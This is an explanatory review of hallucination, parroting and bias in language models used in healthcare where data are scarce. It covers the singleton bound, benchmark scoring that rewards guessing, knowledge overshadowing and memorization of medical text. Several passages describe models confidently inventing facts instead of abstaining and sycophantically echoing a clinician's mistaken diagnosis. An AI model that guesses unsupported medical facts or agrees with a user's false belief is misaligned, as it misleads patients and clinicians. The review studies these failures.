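# Hallucination, parroting and bias in language models used for healthcare where data are scarce

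## Three kinds of error and three meanings of "low-resource"

Large language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece from patterns in an enormous body of earlier text. Patients ask them about symptoms, and clinicians use them to summarize records and get advice on diagnosis and treatment. Their errors include hallucination, parroting and bias. A model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or that its source does not support. It parrots when it repeats text or claims without checking them. It is biased when its answers differ systematically between groups of patients or users for no medical reason.

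One would expect all three kinds of error to be worse where training text is scarce, because a model has less to learn from. This needs to be tested, but the question is ambiguous because "low-resource", the usual term for such settings, can refer to a language, a health system or a medical subject.

### How the models work and what health workers use them for

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining on large amounts of text from books, journals, websites and social media. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion). For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, pretraining adjusts the parameters to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ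 | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, which means giving high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The formula does not account for whether the text is true, so pretraining raises the probability of a false sentence that people often write in the same way as it does for a true one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset, such as medical questions with good answers. Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. This makes models far more useful, but it rewards whatever the raters like, which can include answers that agree with them.

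A trained model picks each token of its answer partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Risks in large language models*, a guide from the Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet), explains that a low temperature of 0.1 to 0.3 keeps the model close to the most probable words, while 0.8 to 1.0 lets in less probable ones. The probabilities may or may not be a good guide to the truth. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to statements match how often those statements are true. Of the statements to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8, about four in five are true.

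*Stochastic Parrots or ICU Experts?* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a review of language models in intensive care, lists how health workers use them. Models answer patients' questions, turn records into discharge summaries and radiology reports, and extract medical terms from notes and match them to codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Matching terms to codes is classification, which is closely related to risk prediction, where the model reads a record and estimates, for example, the chance that the patient will return within a month. Errors reach patients most directly in decision support, where the model proposes a diagnosis or a treatment.

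### Hallucination, parroting and bias

"Hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning then changed. Researchers working on automatic summaries applied the word to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Later, as models became more capable, many researchers used it to mean false statements about the world. The last two senses can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone testing general knowledge would not, because it is true.

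Liu and colleagues want every test to specify which source defines the truth (a document, a database, the world), how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if any of its claims is false by that standard. Suppose a clinic's record gives a child's weight as 31 kg, but the child weighs 13 kg. A summary that repeats the 31 kg figure is faithful to the record but wrong about the child, and anyone who uses it to calculate a drug dose by weight will give far too much.

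Other papers define hallucination differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. *HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating hallucination and factual error as the same thing. It defines a hallucination as output that departs from the training data or the input, which excludes answers that are wrong only because the world has changed since training. That rule is sensible for studying models, but it leaves out errors that can matter to patients, such as recommending a drug that has since been withdrawn. For clinical purposes, it is best to define hallucination widely, as fluent output that is false or that the source text given to the model does not support. This definition does not cover omissions, though Helsedirektoratet rightly treats a missing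 critical fact as a separate risk. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, because definitions vary, differences between benchmark results partly reflect differences in definition.

The term "parroting" alludes to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the risks of ever larger language models. They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random. They argued that training text contains only the form of language, and that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to finding an author with intentions behind any fluent sentence. As a result, readers trust fluent output more than they should.

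On that view, all of a model's output is parroting, including the correct answers. People still dispute this thesis about how models work. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that nobody defined the thesis clearly, and that it is refuted on some readings and sound on others. A common objection is that the parrot comparison fits pretraining but leaves out the later training towards accurate answers.

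In a narrower sense, parroting covers memorization and echoing, which can be tested without settling what models understand. In memorization, a model reproduces passages from its training data, word for word or nearly so. These range from harmless stock phrases to private details, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that users could extract personal information from large models in this way. In echoing, a model adopts a false claim in the prompt, whether from the user's question or from a clinical note. Researchers call echoing sycophancy when it comes from agreeing with the user's stated belief or request.

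Writers also use these terms loosely. Shi and colleagues write that hallucinations make models act like stochastic parrots, although inventing a laboratory value is close to the opposite of copying one. Writers may conflate the two because a program built to continue text plausibly could be expected to both invent and copy.

Much writing on health data uses "bias" to mean a skew in the data. Helsedirektoratet gives examples: journals publish positive findings more often than negative ones, trials have historically enrolled too few women, and less information may exist on Norway's Sami population. Bender, Gebru and colleagues add that people in privileged positions write a disproportionate share of the training text. These skews are possible causes of the error, which is a systematic difference between groups in a model's output, with no medical justification. A model is not biased if it avoids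 certain antibiotics in pregnancy, as doctors do. A single odd answer is not enough to show bias either, because the difference must be systematic.

The three errors can overlap. Suppose a note describes a patient, without grounds, as "drug-seeking". A model that repeats the phrase in its summary is parroting. If it also adds a history of drug use that is not in the note, it is hallucinating too, and if it does this more often for patients of one ethnic group, it is also biased.

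### Scarce text, scarce staff, scarce knowledge

At its core, "low-resource" describes a language with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it, but researchers apply the term broadly. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found 1,073 languages that papers describe as "low-resource" or something similar. These languages have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers each. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers closely and found limited consensus on what the term means. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" because the word should describe a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has.

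Massoud and Ahmadi also scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translations available for each. Nearly three-quarters scored below 10. The scores correlate only moderately with the number of speakers (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). Basque and Welsh score well for their number of speakers because institutions and volunteers have worked on them. The index measures whether material exists, not how good it is, so it may score smaller languages too high.

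Hausa, spoken mainly in northern Nigeria and southern Niger, is the standard example of a language with many speakers and little text. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts its native speakers at over 40 million, and *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) puts its total speakers at 80 to 100 million. Yet fewer than one in a thousand websites use it, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026). The Hausa Wikipedia holds some 622,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Web crawls have produced larger collections, but the survey lists few health resources, one of which is a set of 3,071 translated sentences for emergencies.

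Even so, Adjovi and colleagues call Hausa "mid-resource" because they compare it with Fongbe, a language of Benin with about two million speakers. Much of the Fongbe text on the web comes from a religious site whose terms forbid using it for machine learning.

Medical text is scarcer than text in general. In *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a medical training collection of 25.5 billion tokens in six languages, none of them Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Portuguese. They classify all four as low-resource. Portuguese is low-resource only relative to English, with about a sixth as much text in a general collection they cite.

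A low-resource setting is a health system short of staff, equipment, money or connectivity, regardless of how much text is on the internet. Shi and colleagues use "resource-limited settings" to mean places where up to half of intensive-care patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome die, against about 35% in high-income countries. The setting affects which answers from a language model are useful, since advice to order a CT scan doesn't help where the nearest scanner is a day's journey away. It may also affect the choice of model. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually run on distant computers and need an internet connection, while a locally run model is small enough for ordinary hardware and works offline.

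A subject can also be data-scarce, meaning that little training text describes the disease, population or local practice in question. A rare metabolic disorder may have only a handful of published case reports, even in English, and some facts about it may appear exactly once in the training data (singleton facts). Training data can contain little about local practice even in a rich country. Helsedirektoratet notes that addresses ending in .no made up 0.3% of those in the February 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. A model that writes good Norwegian may still give advice based on American practice. Han and colleagues argue that answers should follow the guidelines of the place where the user is. They suggest retrieval as one way to achieve this, in which software fetches the relevant documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on.

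Each of these shortages can occur without the others. A clinic in rural Uganda may keep its records in English but have no reliable electricity. A Hausa speaker may be a patient in a well-equipped London hospital, and a family in Boston whose child has a rare disease may lack only published knowledge about it. The shortages can also occur together, and the people who face all of them have the most to gain from a good model. But a researcher who tests a model on American examination questions translated into Hausa learns how it handles the language, not how it would perform in a clinic without scanners.

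### An invented case

In an invented example, a nurse at a rural clinic sees a 29-year-old street vendor with three days of fever and cough. She notes a temperature of 38.9 °C, fast breathing, crackles over the right lung, a negative rapid test for malaria and no drug allergies. She pastes the note into a language model and asks it to summarize the note and suggest treatment for the patient's malaria. She writes "malaria" by accident, or out of habit from years when malaria caused most fevers in the district.

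Suppose a model's summary of a patient's note reads, "Chest X-ray shows right-sided pneumonia. Start amoxicillin," but nobody took an X-ray. The diagnosis may well be right and the drug a fair choice, but the X-ray is a hallucination, and the next clinician to read the summary will think the patient has had one. A checker catches this by looking for each of the summary's claims in the note. The checker can't tell from the note whether amoxicillin is right, and needs a guideline or an expert to judge that.

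Now suppose the model answers, "Malaria with cough. Start artemether-lumefantrine", which is a standard malaria treatment. The diagnosis matches the nurse's request but contradicts the only malaria test in the note. Since it lacks support, it is also a hallucination in the wide sense. It is echoing if the request caused it, which the checker can test by deleting "malaria" from the request, running the model again several times, and seeing whether the diagnosis disappears. This echo is sycophancy because it repeats the nurse's own belief. Memorization needs a different check. If the answer contained a paragraph of dosing advice ending with a foreign emergency number, the checker would search for that paragraph in the training data, or in public documents if the developer keeps the data secret.

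Bias can be hard to detect from a single answer. Given a note about a street vendor, a model might reply, "Probable chest infection. Rest and fluids; return in a week if no better." The summary agrees with the note, and the advice might pass for caution. If the model recommends an antibiotic today and a referral for an X-ray when "street vendor" is changed to "bank manager", the difference may be bias, but one such pair proves little because answers vary from run to run. If the gap persists over many runs and many notes, it is bias, since the patient's occupation should not decide whether she gets treatment for these symptoms. The checker has to choose the swap with care, because some changes to the note can justify different advice. If "rural clinic" were changed to "teaching hospital", for example, a change in the X-ray advice could be good medicine.

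### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method covers all of these errors. A theorem can show that the way developers train models leads to some rate of error, under assumptions that real models only partly meet. Memorization experiments measure how much of a model's output is copied from its training text. Researchers test whether a false claim in the prompt causes a false answer by planting one and checking the response. Controlled comparisons change a single detail in a vignette, a short written patient case, to isolate the effect of the patient's identity or setting. Matched questions in two languages isolate the effect of language.

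Expert graders can judge the quality of a model's answers to real questions from health workers in poor countries, though a grade seldom shows why an answer failed. Clinic records show what happens when busy staff use a model, and a randomized trial can show whether the model improves care. Intervention experiments compare a model with and without a remedy, such as retrieval or fine-tuning, to see which errors the remedy reduces and whether it introduces new ones.

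## Theory: why rare facts are invented more often

Language models answer questions about common facts better than questions about rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this gap for models released up to 2022. For each question in a trivia collection, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The count was rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

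Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so the researchers checked this in two ways. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on the questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. It also had about 30% less text to learn from, but this made it only slightly worse overall, so the missing facts probably caused most of the drop.

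Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Newer models have made that estimate look too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 4 million responses from 13 models, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. It also found that these models often failed to produce facts they had stored, especially rare ones, and that reasoning before answering recovered many of them. Models are therefore still less accurate on rare facts, but more because they fail to recall them than because they never stored them. A benchmark can only contain facts that somebody was able to collect and check, and the opening hours of a rural clinic are probably rarer than most of them.

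None of this explains why a model that can't produce a fact invents one. It could say "I don't know".

### The singleton bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model, which has only been pretrained, must invent arbitrary facts at a rate that one can estimate by counting singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data. A fact is arbitrary if nobody could work it out from the rest of the training data. Their example is who ate what for lunch, where and why. A clinic's telephone number is also arbitrary, but the sum of 17 and 38 is not, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic.

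Kalai and Vempala rule out several possible causes of invented facts by assuming that every statement in the training data is true, each document contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and no user asks a misleading question.

Their bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of statements there, counting repeats. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For text generation, calibrated means that the statements the model generates with a given probability z each make up, on average, a share z of natural text.

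The argument uses the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Here it estimates the chance that the next statement from a source contains a fact missing from the training data. Missing facts can't be counted directly, but one can remove a random statement from the training data and check whether its fact appears anywhere else there. The fact is absent from the rest exactly when it is a singleton, meaning that it appears only once in the full data. The share of training statements whose facts are singletons is therefore a good estimate of the chance that a new statement would contain an unseen fact.

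Suppose about 30% of the facts in natural text do not appear in the training data. A calibrated model matches this rate, so it assigns about 30% of its probability to statements outside its training data. Because the facts are arbitrary, the training data provide no basis for separating the true statements in this group from the false ones. The false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 30% goes to falsehoods.

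### Two topics with different floors

An invented example shows how much the singleton rate can matter. The training data holds 100,000 statements on each of two topics. The first is the telephone numbers of hospitals and clinics in large cities, which many directories and websites repeat. The second is the telephone numbers of rural health posts, most of which appear in only one notice. For simplicity, we treat each topic as a separate training set.

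| | City clinics | Rural health posts |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Different numbers | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Numbers that appear once | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Singleton rate | 5% | 60% |
| Least possible hallucination rate if calibrated | 3.3% | 58.3% |

The last row subtracts two small terms, 3r/q and √(6 ln(6/q)/n), where n is the number of statements, r is the ratio of true to false statements that one could make on the topic, and q is the chance that the bound fails, set at 5% in the example. The first term is negligible because each clinic has one right number and perhaps a billion wrong ones. The second is 1.7 percentage points. With only 10,000 statements per topic, it would be 5.4 points, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about the city clinics, though the floor for the rural posts would still be about 55%.

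So the same model, equally well trained on both topics, makes up more than half of what it generates about rural posts and may make up very little about city clinics. Kalai and Vempala prove a version of the theorem for a model that covers several types of fact, each with its own lower bound on the hallucination rate. They also show that no one could prove a much higher bound, because a simple procedure that mixes memorized facts with random guesses is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

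Real models can hallucinate far more than the theorem's minimum rate. Most references to scientific articles appear many times on the web, so the theorem does not explain why models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The BLOOM results fit this explanation, because the model failed on three-quarters of the questions that had about ten relevant documents.

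### Invention as a failed test of validity

Kalai and Vempala's theorem leaves out prompts, and it leaves out the answer "I don't know". With two colleagues they later derived a more general result. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare generating text with an easier task, which is to look at a finished statement and judge whether it is valid. A model that does badly at the second task must also do badly at the first:

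err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv is its error rate on the question "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are wrong statements picked at random from E. The model accepts an item as valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|.
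- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of natural text that those statements make up.

The proof starts by doubling err_iiv, which cancels the half-and-half mix and leaves the share of natural text that the model rejects plus the share of wrong statements that it accepts. Each accepted wrong statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so the second share is smaller than the total probability that the model gives to those statements. The first share is within δ of the probability that the model gives to everything it rejects. The rejected valid statements get at most 1/|E| each, so at most |V|/|E| together, and the rest goes to rejected wrong statements. The probabilities of accepted and rejected wrong statements sum to err, so 2 · err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the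 bound.

Birthdays are a convenient example because a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misjudges 20% of the test items about birthdays, its error rate when it generates birthdays is at least 0.40 − 2/364 − δ, or about 39% if it is well calibrated. For people whose birthdays it has never seen, it can do little better than chance on the test, and the bound approaches 100%. When Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for his own birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

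The singleton result follows as a special case that now covers prompts and abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This version guarantees nothing unless the training set is large, because its sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, still lowers the bound by 12 percentage points at a million examples and by 1.5 at a hundred million.

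The general bound also covers errors unrelated to rarity. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text in tokens rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts them correctly. Falsehoods in the training text also cause errors, which add to the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derived for text without falsehoods.

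Both theorems depend on calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so training pushes δ towards zero. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly and is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only in base models.

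### Why later training leaves guessing in place

The chatbots people ask about their symptoms are base models that developers have trained further, partly to stop them from making things up. That training could teach them to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models.

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing is always the better policy. If two models have the same knowledge and only one answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain, that model will rank below the one that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine use this scoring rule, and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining.

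Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. With t at 0.75, a model that is 60% sure of a drug dose can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it does better to abstain. At 90% sure it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. Ideally the penalty would match the harm that a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the use, but a test built for one medical task could come closer.

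The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim that benchmark scores keep models guessing is an argument about how companies behave, and it is harder to prove. It seems plausible, since developers advertise these scores and use them to choose between versions of a model. If it is right, the damage is greatest where data are scarce, because right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess about a rare disease as readily as one about influenza, and the guess about the rare disease is wrong more often. The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both parts of the explanation, that facts without repeated support in the training data cause unavoidable errors in pretraining, and that accuracy scores then reward models for guessing.

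Some models have learned to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of microbe species, telling them that they could answer "NA". The share of names that a model classified anyway ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, did best, so a model doesn't need to be large to abstain. Llama 3.2 3B, the kind of model that a clinic without internet could run on its own computer, did worst. A model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on this test, and real but obscure species may be harder than made-up ones. Still, the test shows that training can remove most invention about things a model has never read about. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also says that models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain, even though their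 accuracy will never reach 100%.

### Repetition reduces invention and increases copying

Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026) tested the singleton bound experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Nobody can count the singletons in a commercial model's training data, so they trained small models on data they controlled. The simplest were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a hallucination rate of only half the singleton rate is consistent with the bound.

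The bound also suggests that deliberately miscalibrating the model could reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating a few of the training examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned T5-Small, an early language model from Google, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of 28%, and showed it 5% of the examples ten times late in training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, because the model had become overconfident about the repeated facts and guessed less often.

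This result is weaker than it sounds. GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots, improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early in training. Late repetition made it worse. Miao and Kearns also measured the hallucination rate on biographies that the model wrote freely, and a model can lower that rate just by writing more often about the few people it knows best. In a separate test of direct questions, such as the birthday of a named person, T5-Small's accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition, while a copy without it kept slowly improving. Patients mostly ask direct questions, so accuracy on those matters more for them.

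Repetition also makes models memorize. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which memorization grew with the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the training data. Developers usually delete duplicates, partly to limit memorization and partly because duplicates can make a model worse at handling new material. After deletion, some repeated facts appear only once. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, showing the model each record many times should reduce invention, but it also makes the model more likely to reproduce a patient's details word for word. How much medical models copy in practice has to be measured.

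A model could avoid invention altogether by copying. Kalai and colleagues mention a base model that only recites random passages from error-free training data, so it never makes a false statement. Such a model would be useless for a patient whose case nobody has written up.

### When common facts displace rare ones

A language model can overlook a fact that appears many times in its training data in favour of a more common one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for this. It happens when a question contains several conditions and the model answers as if the less familiar one weren't there. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the Chinese model Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because the more familiar condition, "machine learning", led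 it to ignore "African".

To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial data made up entirely of true statements. The statements came in pairs of groups that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one group was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The researchers then counted how often a model gave the common answer where the rare one was correct, relative to how often it gave the common answer where that was correct. This ratio R followed a simple law:

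R = α · log(P/P₀)

P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants found by experiment. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. R also grew with model size, and with the length of the whole question relative to the part that distinguishes the rare case. When the team fine-tuned existing models on new tasks, the law predicted their hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8%.

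Doctors use primaquine to clear one type of malaria parasite from the liver, but the drug can destroy the red blood cells of people with an inherited deficiency of the enzyme G6PD. Suppose a training set contains a hundred passages recommending primaquine for every one that warns of this. A model that gets a question about a patient with G6PD deficiency may recommend the drug anyway, because the warning is outnumbered, even though it appears many times in the training data and so is not a singleton.

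G6PD deficiency is most common among people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, so the wrong answers would fall mainly on them, and hallucination would become bias. Even if the model used the same words for every patient, its advice would be right for one group and systematically wrong for another. The singleton bound has a similar consequence. If most facts about one population appear once in the training data and most facts about another appear many times, a calibrated base model will invent more about the first, even if every training sentence was true and free of prejudice.

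The effect of length could matter for clinical notes, where a single word such as "pregnant" may appear among several hundred others. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked GPT-4o about Schrödinger's box, the thought experiment in which a cat has an even chance of survival, but said that the cat was already dead when it went in. GPT-4o correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when the description of the box was longer. This is a single anecdote, and the law was measured in models with at most 13 billion parameters. The finding that larger models overshadow more also seems at odds with benchmark results showing that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored nearly every fact tested. Both could be true, because a more common fact can still overshadow one that a model has stored, but the law may not hold unchanged for frontier models.

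### Which medical facts the theory covers

The 2024 theorem left open whether a model could escape hallucination simply by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, have since answered this within the same mathematical framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement outside its training data. A hallucinating model obviously innovates, since all the training data are true. They proved that the reverse nearly always holds as well. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, U the set of statements missing from the training data, and q the chance that the bound fails. Then

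hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(q·|U|))

With a thousand true statements, a million unseen ones and q at 5%, the factor in brackets is 0.98, so at least 98% of the new statements the model makes up are false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data can't solve the problem by itself as long as the model keeps making new statements. On this account, repeating examples helps because it makes a model innovate less, but a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never innovates, which means it must parrot or abstain.

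The result rests on the assumption that an unseen true statement looks no more likely than an unseen false one. This is roughly right for telephone numbers but wrong for much of medicine, where a model can use physiology, drug classes and arithmetic to work out things it has never read. For example, it can calculate a child's dose by multiplying by weight, and partly infer the symptoms of a rare metabolic disorder from the missing enzyme. Standard treatments are also not singletons, because textbooks and guidelines repeat them often. The theorems apply most directly to details that cannot be inferred from other facts, such as which clinic stocks a certain antivenom or what happened to the only published patient with a given mutation. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's answers may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation, because it supplies information about truth that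 the training text lacks.

The theory doesn't cover summaries of patient records either. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model should add an X-ray to a note that doesn't mention one, because a program could check the summary against the note and remove anything unsupported. Models still make such errors, but singletons don't explain them. A model that can look things up also doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. This helps only if the search finds the answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search fails, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing.

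The theorems apply less clearly to low-resource languages, because they concern facts, however those facts are phrased. If a treatment appears once in Hausa and ten thousand times in English, it is a singleton only for a model that can't connect the two languages. Kandpal and colleagues studied only English, so they didn't test how well models make that connection. If models do it well, a shortage of Hausa text should cause less invention than a shortage of text about the places where Hausa speakers live. For example, if the telephone number of a health post in northern Nigeria appears in only one notice, it is a singleton even for a model that connects the two languages well.

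## Memorization experiments: what medical models copy from their training data

Repeating text in training makes a model invent less but memorize more. Anyone who has the training data can measure how much a model has memorized by giving it only the opening of a passage it saw in training and comparing its continuation with the original. If the two share a long enough run of identical tokens, the passage counts as memorized.

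Researchers look for long matches as evidence of memorization because short ones are common. For example, thousands of hospital notes continue "The patient was brought to the emergency" with the same word. Researchers usually require 30 or 50 identical tokens in a row, or roughly 20 to 40 English words. They also test the general model that developers adapted to make the medical one. If the general model was not trained on the passage, its results show how often stock phrases or good guessing produce a match.

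This test can miss a copy if a single word is changed. Suppose a model reproduces a 59-token passage about insulin but writes "physician" instead of "doctor" at the 30th token. That leaves two matching runs of 29 tokens, both too short for the test to detect, though any reader would call the passage a copy. Looser measures score how much wording two texts share overall, or how similar their meanings are. They catch near-copies, but they also give high scores to a model that has learned the subject properly, because two correct accounts of how to treat anaphylaxis will resemble each other.

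Researchers can run the test only on models whose training data they have, which rules out most frontier models. They use models with published data or models they trained themselves, and most of these are small and open.

### Guidelines, hospital notes and research papers

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications*, studied general models that developers had pretrained further on medical text, a process called continued pretraining. The team, based mainly at Yale, gave each model passage openings of 50 to 500 tokens and let it write up to 500 more. The table shows the share of passages for which a model, given a 50-token opening, reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row.

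| Training text | Medical model | Copied by medical model | Copied by Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron-7B | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Hospital notes | Me-LLaMA-13B | 15.32% | 0.10% |
| Research abstracts | Meditron-7B | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Full research articles | Meditron-7B | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| General text | Meditron-7B | 1.95% | 2.27% |

Larger models copied more. Meditron-70B, ten times the size of Meditron-7B, reproduced runs of text from 21.78% of the guideline passages. Size may therefore explain a little of the gap on hospital notes, where the medical model had 13 billion parameters and the comparison model had 7 billion, but it can't explain a 150-fold difference. Looser measures of copying flagged up to twice as many passages as the strict ones.

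Li and colleagues conclude that medical models memorize far more than general ones, for which earlier work found rates of about 0.1%. Their figures support this only for guidelines and hospital notes. Meditron-7B copied less from research papers than from the general text its developers had mixed into its training data, so medical content alone doesn't explain why models copy more from guidelines and notes.

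Fine-tuning on exam questions leads to a different kind of copying. The questions are short, so long runs of copied text are rare. The team instead removed one of the four answer options from questions in the fine-tuning data and asked the model to supply it. Med-Llama-3, which has 8 billion parameters, regenerated the exact option for 15% of questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Llama 3, the model it was built on, did so for 6%. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, the figures were 18% and 14%. Some options are easy to guess, and Llama 3 may also have been fine-tuned on the questions, since its fine-tuning data are secret. The original LLaMA, whose fine-tuning data are public and contain neither collection, regenerated 3% of the options on MedQA and 6% on MedMCQA.

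Some of this copying depends on how developers train the model. A published version of PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, reproduced 30-token runs from 18% of MedQA questions, but a version the Yale team fine-tuned did so for only 3%. The team suspects the original developers trained their version for too long. Fine-tuning also taught models things they could apply to new questions, raising Meditron-7B's accuracy on MedQA questions outside the fine-tuning data from 27% to 47%.

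Fine-tuning removes little of what a model has already memorized. After fine-tuning on exam questions, Meditron-7B still reproduced 50-token runs from 7.9% of guideline passages, down from 8.85%. It still copied about 79% of the passages that the earlier version had copied when the opening was 50 tokens long, and about 93% when it was 500. Of all the passages that either version copied, both copied 72% and 87%, respectively. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so more extensive retraining might erase more.

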